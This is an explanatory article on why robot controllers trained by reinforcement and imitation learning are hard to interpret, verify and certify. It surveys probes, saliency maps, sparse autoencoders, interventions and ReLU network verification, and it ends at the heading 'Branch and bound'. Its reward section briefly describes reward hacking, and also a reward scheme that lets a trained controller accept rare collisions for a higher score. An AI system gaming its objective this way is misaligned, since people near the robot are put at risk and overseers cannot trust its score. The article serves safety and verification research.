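# Why robot controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning are hard to interpret, verify and certify

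## How a robot learns a controller, and what must be shown before it is used

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Robotics engineers use it to produce controllers, the functions that turn what a robot senses into what it does next. The machine-learning literature calls them policies. On a walking robot, the controller takes in joint angles and the tilt of the body and sends a command to every motor many times a second. Controllers trained this way now run on commercial robots and manage some tasks that conventional control handles badly. But before a robot works beside a warehouse picker or helps a patient out of bed, somebody has to show that it will behave acceptably. This is difficult because an engineer can understand and check much less of a trained network than of a program that people wrote.

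### State, action and reward

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a robot as the smallest set of variables that, together with future commands, determines its future motion. For a simple wheeled robot, position and velocity may be enough. The variables needed depend on the purpose. Software that steers a car through a city can ignore the tyres and suspension, but software for a racing car has to include them. A robot's sensors seldom measure the whole state, so the software has to estimate the rest. A satellite receiver, for example, measures position but not heading.

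An action is the command that the controller issues, such as a motor torque or an acceleration. The reward is a number that scores each step according to a formula the engineers write, perhaps one point for each metre forward and minus a hundred for a fall. The aim of training is to make these numbers add up to as much as possible. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), a review of whole-body control for humanoid robots, gives the objective in its standard form, the expected discounted reward:

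J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here π is the controller; r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps; and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. E is the expected value, an average over everything that varies by chance, such as the starting position or sensor noise.

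Maximising that average can favour an unsafe controller. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points and a hurried controller collides once in 100,000 runs. Leaving discounting aside, it loses an average of 0.01 points per run to collisions. If hurrying gains it 0.02 points per run, it has the better score and training will favour it. Engineers can raise the penalty, but a reward can only count collisions against the score, not rule them out. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe a further weakness called reward hacking, in which training produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody intended. They favour adding a specification, an exact statement of what the robot must always or never do.

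### The training loop

Training starts with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. A simulator places a virtual robot in some starting state. The network computes probabilities for the possible actions, the program draws one of them, and the simulator works out the next state and the reward. This repeats until the robot falls over or the time runs out. The training algorithm then goes back over the run and changes the weights, so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable and the disappointing ones less so. In REINFORCE, the simplest of the algorithms that Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, works through, the change after each action is

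Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for all the weights, G is the discounted reward that followed action a in state s, b is the reward expected from that state, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. Robotics engineers more often use a refinement called Proximal Policy Optimization, which restrains how far a single update can shift the controller. In both cases the update depends on how much reward followed an action. It contains no term for why the action worked, and the finished network carries no record of reasons.

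Training takes an enormous number of attempts, and failed attempts on a real machine are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so most of it happens in simulation. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, from the robot maker Figure, describes simulating thousands of humanoids walking in parallel, which produced years' worth of training data in a few hours.

*Training a humanoid robot for hard work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, describes how Boston Dynamics taught its 90 kg humanoid, Atlas, to carry a small fridge. The engineers began with an animation of the movement. In simulation, they rewarded Atlas for staying close to the animation and keeping the fridge in position in its grippers, while the simulator pushed and pulled at both robot and fridge. Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours, with the weight of the fridge, the friction of the floor and the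 strength of the motors varying slightly between runs. The engineers then tested the real robot and used the measurements in the next round of training. They did this because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the physical world. They describe this gap as very small for Atlas but perhaps impossible to close.

### What comes out of training

When training ends, the engineers freeze the weights, leaving a fixed function from numbers to numbers. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes this function layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next,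 and the last layer gives the action. Some robot models also keep a short memory or add random noise, but their weights also stay fixed until someone retrains the network.

The network's weights and biases are its parameters, and their number ranges from thousands to billions. A network with 30 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 12 motor commands has about 7,000. The balance and coordination network described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has 10 million and issues commands a thousand times a second. Vision-language-action models are larger still. They start from a network trained on web images and text, and learn to turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movement. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) found sizes from 0.45 billion to 55 billion parameters, with most recent models between 3 and 7 billion.

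A classic hand-designed controller for one robot joint sets torque = k·(target angle − angle) − c·(turning speed). The parameter k is a stiffness, like that of a spring, and c is a damping. If the joint overshoots its target, a technician knows to raise c. Nobody could describe the role of any single weight among the 10 million in Figure's network this way. Real hand-written control software is seldom as simple as two parameters, and the 109,504 lines of C++ that Figure's network replaced were probably hard to read. But an engineer could search those lines for the part that handles a stumble and see what it did.

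Engineers accept the loss because controllers are so hard to write by hand. Santana says the two main difficulties are extracting useful features from cameras and other rich sensors, and finding the right non-linear mapping from those features to the motors. It is less clear how much reliability Figure gained from this trade-off. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company gave no error rates for its four-minute kitchen demonstration and did not say how many attempts the footage took.

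### Where learned controllers work in 2026

Such a network can also be trained by imitation learning, in which people demonstrate the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the weights until the network reproduces what they did. *RL²-VLA* (2026) describes imitation learning as maximising the probability that the network assigns to the demonstrated actions, and reinforcement learning as maximising expected cumulative reward. Both methods produce the same kind of network, so nearly everything about interpreting and verifying one applies to either.

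Reinforcement learning is strongest in legged movement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) lists four-legged walking among its mature uses, with ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics reporting that they use it in their robots for work such as industrial inspection. Humanoids are following. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has opened a centre in Georgia to train and test Atlas and plans to use about 25,000 of the robots on its car production lines over the next few years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). The logistics company GXO aims to use up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*).

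Robots learn to work with their hands mostly by imitation, which Kadam and Parsa describe as the default for vision-language-action models. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that builds such models, published results from a customer's warehouse where a robot packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with people stepping in remotely for the remainder. The company explains that demonstrations alone easily produce a robot that succeeds half of the time, but very rarely one that succeeds every time. Its method Recap therefore adds human corrections and then reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. Kadam and Parsa report that this more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of the tasks tried, which included folding laundry and making espresso. Figure's balance network combines imitation and reinforcement learning differently.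 It is trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement as the target.

### A braking controller small enough to check by hand

None of these networks fits on a page, but a very small one can show what there is to prove. A robot drives straight towards a worker who is standing still. It is d metres away and moves at v metres per second. Its network computes

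h1 = max(0, d − 2v)

h2 = max(0, d − 2v − 0.2)

a = 5·h1 − 5·h2 − 0.5

and the robot holds the acceleration a, in m/s², for 0.1 s before the network computes a new one.

The term 2v is the distance the robot would cover in two seconds at its present speed. If the gap is no larger than that, h1 and h2 are both zero and the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s². If the gap is larger by 0.2 m or more, h1 exceeds h2 by exactly 0.2, so a = 5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the robot speeds up at 0.5 m/s², the most it can command. Between these two cases, the command rises linearly from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s² and passes through zero at the halfway point. Roughly, the robot speeds up when the gap exceeds two seconds' travel and brakes otherwise.

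| d (m) | v (m/s) | h1 | h2 | a (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| 2.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 2.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

This network's nine parameters were not learned but set by hand to round numbers, so that a reader can check every step. It is an ordinary ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. It also illustrates a closed loop, meaning the controller and the robot's physics together, in which each output affects the next input. In the first row of the table, the output is an acceleration of +0.5 m/s². After 0.1 s at that acceleration, the robot has a speed of 1.05 m/s and a distance of 2.8975 m, which are the network's next inputs.

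### Interpretation, proof and new conditions

Critics of learned controllers often combine three separate complaints: that nobody can interpret the controllers, that nobody can verify them, and that nobody can trust them in new conditions. Progress on one of these problems may not help with the others.

To interpret a controller is to read the reasons for its actions from its parameters. A controller is opaque if nobody can do this. The braking controller is not opaque, since the 2 in front of v is clearly a time gap in seconds. It can still run into the worker, but even a reader who understands the controller perfectly has to do a further calculation to find this out. At 3 m/s the robot starts to brake when the gap is 6 m, but stopping from that speed at 0.5 m/s² takes 9 m, so it reaches the worker at about 1.7 m/s.

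Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a specification holds for every case in a stated range. For example, a line of algebra proves the specification "whenever the gap is two seconds' travel or less, the command is −0.5 m/s²" for every distance and speed. A computer can sometimes prove a comparable statement about a network with thousands of weights that no human could read, so engineers can verify a network without first interpreting it. But a proof covers only its specification. This one concerns only the network's output, so it remains true even when the robot approaching at 3 m/s brakes too late and hits the worker. To rule out the collision, the proof must cover the closed loop.

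Even a proof about the closed loop depends on assumptions about the world. At 1.5 m/s the braking controller needs 2.25 m to stop and starts braking at 3 m, which leaves a margin of 0.75 m. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, it needs 4.5 m. A worker walking towards the robot reduces the margin further, and the network has no input for the worker's movement. The effect of a change in conditions is harder to predict for trained networks, which can do better or worse than expected. Atlas trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds and then carried a fridge weighing more than 100 pounds, but Kadam and Parsa review vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores that fail after small changes to the scene. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes.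 A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

The difficulties are related. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026), which is about controlling airflow in high-speed flight, argues that interpretable controllers are easier to explain, explainable ones are easier to test for new conditions, and those that generalise for identifiable reasons are easier to certify. This is a sensible argument for building readable controllers, but a weaker description of what certification requires, because the braking controller is interpretable and explainable and would still need a speed limit.

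### Verification, validation and certification

In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the system and its specification suit the intended purpose and setting. For the braking robot, the algebra above is verification, while validation means finding out whether two seconds is a sensible gap in a real aisle, where floors get wet and workers turn round without looking. Certification is an authorized body's formal decision, based on both kinds of evidence, that a product meets a standard or a law. It applies to a stated range of conditions, called the operating domain, which here might be dry floors and speeds up to 1.5 m/s.

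Researchers use these words differently. Manganaris and colleagues count falsification as a validation method. Falsification searches for a counterexample, a concrete input or starting state for which the specification fails. It is good at finding faults, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the specification always holds. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also starts from the point that trials alone cannot rule out failures, and uses "certify" to mean obtaining a mathematical proof after training and before deployment. Everett also asks how to "certify" learning machines in this sense.

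A certificate of that sort is a theorem about a model of the robot. A regulator certifies the product itself, and so also needs evidence about how the product differs from the model. Everett observes that the models engineers use for design usually differ from the systems they deploy. Both the theorem and this evidence apply to one particular set of weights. In the warehouses that use Physical Intelligence's models, each human intervention supplies data for training the next version, which is a different function, so the old proofs do not automatically hold for it.

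## Why the trained network is hard to interpret

An engineer can print every weight in a trained controller and record every number the network computes while the robot moves, but few of these numbers represent anything people have a word for.

### Many features in few neurons

In the braking controller, the unit h1 measures only how far the gap exceeds two seconds' travel. The units of a trained network, or neurons, seldom measure a single quantity. A feature is a quantity that a network represents, such as whether the gripper is near a bowl. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that a controller represents far more features than a layer has neurons. The result is superposition, in which each neuron mixes parts of many features and each feature spreads over several neurons.

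Suppose two neurons must represent three features: a worker is near, the load is heavy, and the floor slopes. The network can give each feature its own direction, 120° apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the floor slopes, the neurons output (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can take the dot product of these outputs with each feature's direction, which gives 1 for the slope and about −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. But an engineer who watches only the first neuron cannot tell a heavy load from a sloping floor, since both give −0.5. The scheme also depends on the features rarely occurring together. If all three are present, the outputs cancel to (0, 0), the same as if none were.

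### A reward is not a design

People who write a controller by hand usually leave behind comments, diagrams and requirements. Training leaves only weights, so nobody can trace a requirement to the part of the network that meets it. The reward scores results but doesn't specify how to achieve them, so the network may use a method an engineer wouldn't guess.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. They found no estimate of path length in the activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) that hold its plan, though one might expect an estimate because the network lost 0.1 points for each move in training. The network extends several candidate paths a few squares at a time and usually chooses the shorter one because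 it connects first. With this knowledge, the researchers could make the network take the longer of two paths.

Training can also leave traces that serve no purpose. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) describe a network for a small strategy game that predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. They attribute this to the training algorithm learning from the network's moves while some were still random. The finished network attacked an ally only when it had no other option, but the exaggerated predictions stayed in its weights.

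### Delayed effects and memory

A controller can make a mistake well before the failure it causes, so explaining its last command may not explain the failure. The braking robot that approaches at 3 m/s hits the worker about 2.5 seconds after it starts to brake. It issues about 25 commands in that time, all for full braking, so an engineer who examined only the last one would find nothing wrong. In Sokoban, too, one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, contrast such sequences of decisions with image classification, where a network gives one picture one label and an explanation only has to cover that decision.

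Some networks also have memory. The Sokoban network takes in the board and a block of numbers carried over from the previous step, called the hidden state, so it can make different moves on two identical boards. Taufeeque and colleagues divided the hidden state into 96 channels, each with one number per square, and identified 59 that hold the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To explain an action of such a controller, an engineer needs the history as well as the current sensor readings.

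### Saliency maps

A saliency map uses colour to show how much each part of a single input, usually an image, influences a trained network's output. The simplest method is to blur or mask one region at a time and record how much the output changes.

The braking controller has two inputs, distance and speed, so its map has two entries. At a distance of 2.15 m and a speed of 1 m/s, adding 0.01 m to the distance raises the command by 0.05 m/s², and adding 0.01 m/s to the speed lowers it by 0.10 m/s². Speed therefore counts twice as much as distance. At 3 m, neither change has any effect because the command is already at its maximum, so both entries are zero even though the robot is speeding up because the distance is large.

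Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers had used such maps to explain networks that play Atari video games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three typical explanations, using versions of the games in which they could move objects at will.

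Experiments on two games did not support the explanations that the saliency maps suggested. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and trained networks often dig a tunnel through the wall. The maps light up around the tunnel, which suggests that it is a target. When the researchers shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the bright area faded for shifts in one direction and grew stronger for shifts in the other. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps marked the displayed score as important. When the researchers froze the score, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers, the network's play deteriorated by differing amounts, but the maps hardly changed. Enemies also seemed to light up as they approached, but measurements showed almost no relation between distance and brightness.

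The researchers concluded that saliency maps are a useful exploratory tool but cannot explain behaviour on their own. They recommended that anyone who bases a claim on a map state which objects it marks, what the network has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment could refute the claim. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically draw maps for one network in a few situations and judge them by eye.

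Exploring a network with saliency maps can still reveal what it relies on. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a test of a Breakout network that had come to rely on hint pixels, a few green dots in the picture. After watching the network play, 67.7% of participants thought it mainly used the ball, but once they had seen the saliency maps, 67.7% named the dots.

### Probing for a plan

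A probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen concept from a network's activations. The researcher trains it on recorded activations, each with its correct label, to find a direction in activation space, then scores how well that direction predicts the labels of new recordings.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to test whether a Sokoban network plans ahead. The network had learned only by playing, without being given a model of the game. The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two labels for each square of the 8×8 board: the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which a box will next leave it, or "never". Each probe had 160 parameters and saw only the 32 activations for one square, yet it predicted the labels far better than a similar probe given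 the board itself. This suggests that the network makes the predictions and the probe only reads them. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps before its first move, the plans became more accurate as it kept computing.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan determines the moves. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the activations at the start of the long route. They repeated this with random vectors of similar size for comparison. The table gives the share of levels in which the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

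| Layer changed | Player, probe direction | Player, random direction | Box, probe direction | Box, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison is needed because meaningless changes alone often made the player or the box take a longer route. The gap is still wide enough to show that the network uses the plan.

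Taufeeque and colleagues studied another network of the same design without relying on probes. They inspected its 96 channels one by one and found that many directly mark where a box or the player will go. Changing the channels for the player's movement produced the intended move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using a probe. They attribute this difference to probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They also understood the mechanism well enough to extend it. When they multiplied the strength of the connections that lengthen a path by 1.4, a network trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. However, they could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

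A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on several vision-language-action models, and the probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told one of these models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs.

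### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only concepts that somebody thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that takes one vector of activations, x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here u₁ to uₘ are the directions, each α is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

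‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For the two neurons described earlier, a dictionary of three directions could have a separate α for the worker, the load and the slope.

The autoencoder's features come without names. Ahmed and colleagues first fixed a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was on, and the name had to pass again on runs not used to choose it. On OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, names passed even for a task that the autoencoder had not been trained on, while single neurons yielded no names.

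The named features were better for detecting failures than for explaining them. For π0.5 in simulation, an alarm based on them caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful runs. Ahmed and colleagues then had a language model turn the features into a written diagnosis. The diagnosis gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule did. On a real arm, the main version of the alarm was not clearly better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the recordings, since the operator stopped a failing arm after about two seconds.

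An autoencoder can also reconstruct a model's activations accurately overall but lose information the model needs to act. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with reconstructions that averaged over the 50 positions where the model prepares its next movements. The reconstructions captured over 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. With an autoencoder that kept the positions separate, it was 81%. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against expecting clean features in robot models. Many of these methods come from language models, where researchers can check an internal direction against readable words, whereas a robot model outputs motor commands.

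### Changing the internals of robot models

Saliency maps, probes and autoencoders produce hypotheses about what information a network uses. Researchers test these hypotheses with causal interventions, in which they change chosen activations while the network runs and observe how this affects its behaviour.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues looked for neurons associated with words such as "slow", "fast" and "up", and held them at a fixed high value. In simulation, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's arm move on average 28% further than the "slow" ones. In experiments with a real arm and a related model, π0-FAST, the "low" neurons produced lower movements, while the "high" neurons made little difference. For speed, the researchers compared the commands without executing them. The "slow" neurons produced smaller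 commands, while the "fast" neurons made little difference.

Ahmed and colleagues did the same with their named features. On OpenVLA, twelve of fourteen movement features pushed the arm in the direction they were named for, raising the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. On π0.5, the features had the opposite effect. Holding the feature for movement along +x at a high value reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. The feature's name correctly predicted the arm's next movement, but an engineer who used the feature to steer the arm would have sent it the wrong way.

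Grant and colleagues changed far more at once by recording π0.5's activations during one task and writing them over its activations during a different task in a different scene. Over 1,968 simulated trials, leaving out near ties, the commands matched the recorded task 99.6% of the time. The figures for two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, were only 52.1% and 57.0%. On a real arm, the researchers also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on the wrong block or on nothing.

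The researchers conclude that these models store movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why robots fail when someone shifts an object slightly. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers. They used recorded activations to overwrite layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer part that generates movement. These layers are so close to the output that the recorded activations may be little more than the motor commands, and replaying those would send any robot to the old position. Without the overwriting, the real arm went to the object in its new place.

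The robot models in these experiments learned mainly by imitation, and the networks that learned by reinforcement play games. Reinforcement learning has had its greatest success in robotics with walking, but *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) still describes the internal decision process of networks trained to walk as a black box.

### Whether explanations help people predict behaviour

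An explanation should help its reader predict what the robot will do, but researchers do not always check whether it does. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers routinely skip tests with people or only ask participants how well they think they understood the explanation.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) show why opinions are not enough to evaluate explanations in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained networks to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards: for eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving and losing a life quickly. One hundred participants saw explanations of the networks' decisions and had to identify each network's goal. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

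| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

When participants were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. A recording of behaviour worked best as an explanation, but it does not show what happens inside the network.

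Earlier studies of saliency maps had similar results. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that maps of important objects helped people predict a Pac-Man player's moves no more than plain screenshots did. Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people without AI training, showing them saliency maps, bars with the network's predictions for each type of reward, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both described the network significantly better than the group that saw neither. Only eight participants noticed that the network was overly sensitive to penalties, and all eight had seen the bars.

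Written explanations have done better. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted a network's next action before and after reading an explanation by a language model. The odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high as with simpler explanations or none, and about the same as with explanations by human experts. However, predicting the next action is easier than recognising a goal, and neither study asked people to foresee a dangerous failure. A participant quoted in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) recognised the difficulty, saying that even a hundred videos of the same behaviour would not help "because I need to refute".

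### Whether anyone needs to understand the controller

Engineers may not need to interpret a controller, since they can check its behaviour without doing so. An explanation can be convincing and false, as many people who judged the Ms. Pac-Man players discovered. Engineers also don't need to know why a robot is about to fail in order to stop it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that monitoring can prevent unsafe outcomes but does not explain why the controller behaves as it does.

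People write specifications from the failures they can think of, and a proof covers no others. Hardly anyone would have thought to require that a Breakout network ignore green dots. A care robot that recognised a patient's arm by the colour of the sleeve could satisfy every limit on force and speed and still take hold of the wrong thing when the patient changed clothes. Examining the inside of the network can also show what to repair. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. Nobody can tell from the outside whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early.

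This reply is right about specifications, but it assumes a fuller understanding of the network than anyone has achieved. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels of a network for a board game, and any of those channels could contain a failure that the specifications don't list. Testing can also reveal unexpected failures. Grant and colleagues only had to change the instruction given to π0.5 to find that it ignores the word "not". The dispute therefore depends on whether an hour spent on the network's internals uncovers more unlisted failures than an hour of additional testing, which none of these studies measured. At present, interpretation is most useful as a source of new specifications. Once somebody has noticed the green dots, engineers can require that the output stay the same when the dots change, and then check this by proof or by test. Controllers that are readable by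 design, such as decision trees, would make unlisted failures easier to find.

### What an explanation must deliver to count as safety evidence

Suppose a manufacturer tells a certifier that a certain feature comes on whenever a worker is within two metres, and that this feature makes the robot brake. The claim is evidence only if it is stated so that an experiment could refute it, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. The experiment also has to measure how often the feature stays off when a worker is near, because that error is dangerous and matters more to a certifier than the feature coming on when no worker is near. Ahmed and colleagues require a concept to be true nearly every time its feature is on. Their rule also sets a minimum for how often the feature is on when the concept is true, but only to exclude chance matches.

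Next, the manufacturer has to show that the feature causes the braking. This means switching the feature on and off in the closed loop and comparing the effects with those of random changes of the same size. The test is needed because π0.5's reversed features show that a feature can predict behavior well but mislead about its cause. The trials have to cover the whole operating domain, including rare combinations of conditions in which features might cancel each other out.

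The hardest part is accounting for the rest of the network. Even if the feature always triggers braking, other parts of the network might override it, so the manufacturer needs a limit on what the unexplained activations can do. π0.5 failed after a reconstruction that was 95% complete, which shows how much a small remainder can matter. The explanation should also help the people who will rely on it predict the robot's behaviour, including its failures, as measured by how many more predictions they get right with it than without it.

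Finally, retraining casts doubt on this evidence, just as it does on a proof. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of an internal direction can shift between models and tasks, so the manufacturer would have to find the feature again and repeat the tests.

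## Proving properties of the network on its own

To verify a network, an engineer asks whether any input in a set X gives an output outside a set Y. X contains the inputs of interest, usually as a range for each sensor reading, and Y contains the acceptable outputs. For the braking controller, X could be every combination of a distance between 2.0 and 2.4 m and a speed between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s, and Y every command between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s².

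A verifier is a program that answers such queries. It finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

Counterexamples are easy to check. Suppose the engineer requires the robot to brake everywhere in X. At 2.4 m and 1.0 m/s, the network commands an acceleration of +0.5 m/s², so running it once on that input shows that it violates the requirement. Proving that no counterexample exists is harder because X contains infinitely many inputs.

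### Why an exact answer can take so long

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to one linear formula, and standard software can quickly find its highest and lowest values. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. The braking controller has four, one of which is impossible because h2 cannot be on while h1 is off. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

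Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no shortcut is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They translated one of these problems, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every clause.

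In the translation, each letter becomes an input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum of these values. With m clauses, the output can reach m only if some choice satisfies them all, so a verifier that answers "can the output reach m?" has solved the puzzle.

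The translation also has to exclude fractions, since three inputs of ⅓ would satisfy a clause without any of them being true. Katz and colleagues therefore added the quantity max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x, where ε is a small number. This quantity equals ε only if x is 0 or 1. But they required it only to lie between 0 and ε, which is true for every input from 0 to 1, including fractions. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed this error and another gap in the proof. It also showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The explosive growth in computing time comes from the neurons whose mode is undecided, so if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, the time grows only moderately with the rest of the network.

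### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by computing an over-approximation of the outputs, which is a simpler, possibly larger set that contains all of them. If this set lies inside Y, the property is proved. If part of it lies outside Y, the property may still be true, and the verifier has to analyze the network more precisely.

Of the ways to get such a set, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It passes lower and upper bounds on each quantity through the network. In the braking example, write z for d − 2v, which ranges from 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 to 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4. Then h1 lies between 0 and 0.4, and h2, whose input is z − 0.2, lies between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the command is 5 × 0 − 5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the upper bound is 5 × 0.4 − 5 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. This range is three times as wide as the true one because the method treats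 h1 and h2 as independent. The upper bound combines h1 = 0.4 with h2 = 0, but whenever h1 is 0.4, h2 is 0.2.

Linear relaxation keeps track of such connections. The graph of a ReLU has a bend at zero, and the relaxation encloses it between two straight lines. If the neuron's input s can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

α·s ≤ max(0, s) ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. For h1 the upper line is 0.5z + 0.2. For h2 a lower line with slope 0.5 is 0.5z − 0.1. Substituting both into the formula for the command gives

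a ≤ 5·(0.5z + 0.2) − 5·(0.5z − 0.1) − 0.5 = 1.0

The terms with z cancel, and the same procedure gives a lower bound of −1.0. A slope of 0 would have given 1.5 again, so good verifiers search for the best slopes. According to Everett, tighter relaxations generally take more computing time, and every relaxation becomes looser as the input set grows.

### Branch and bound

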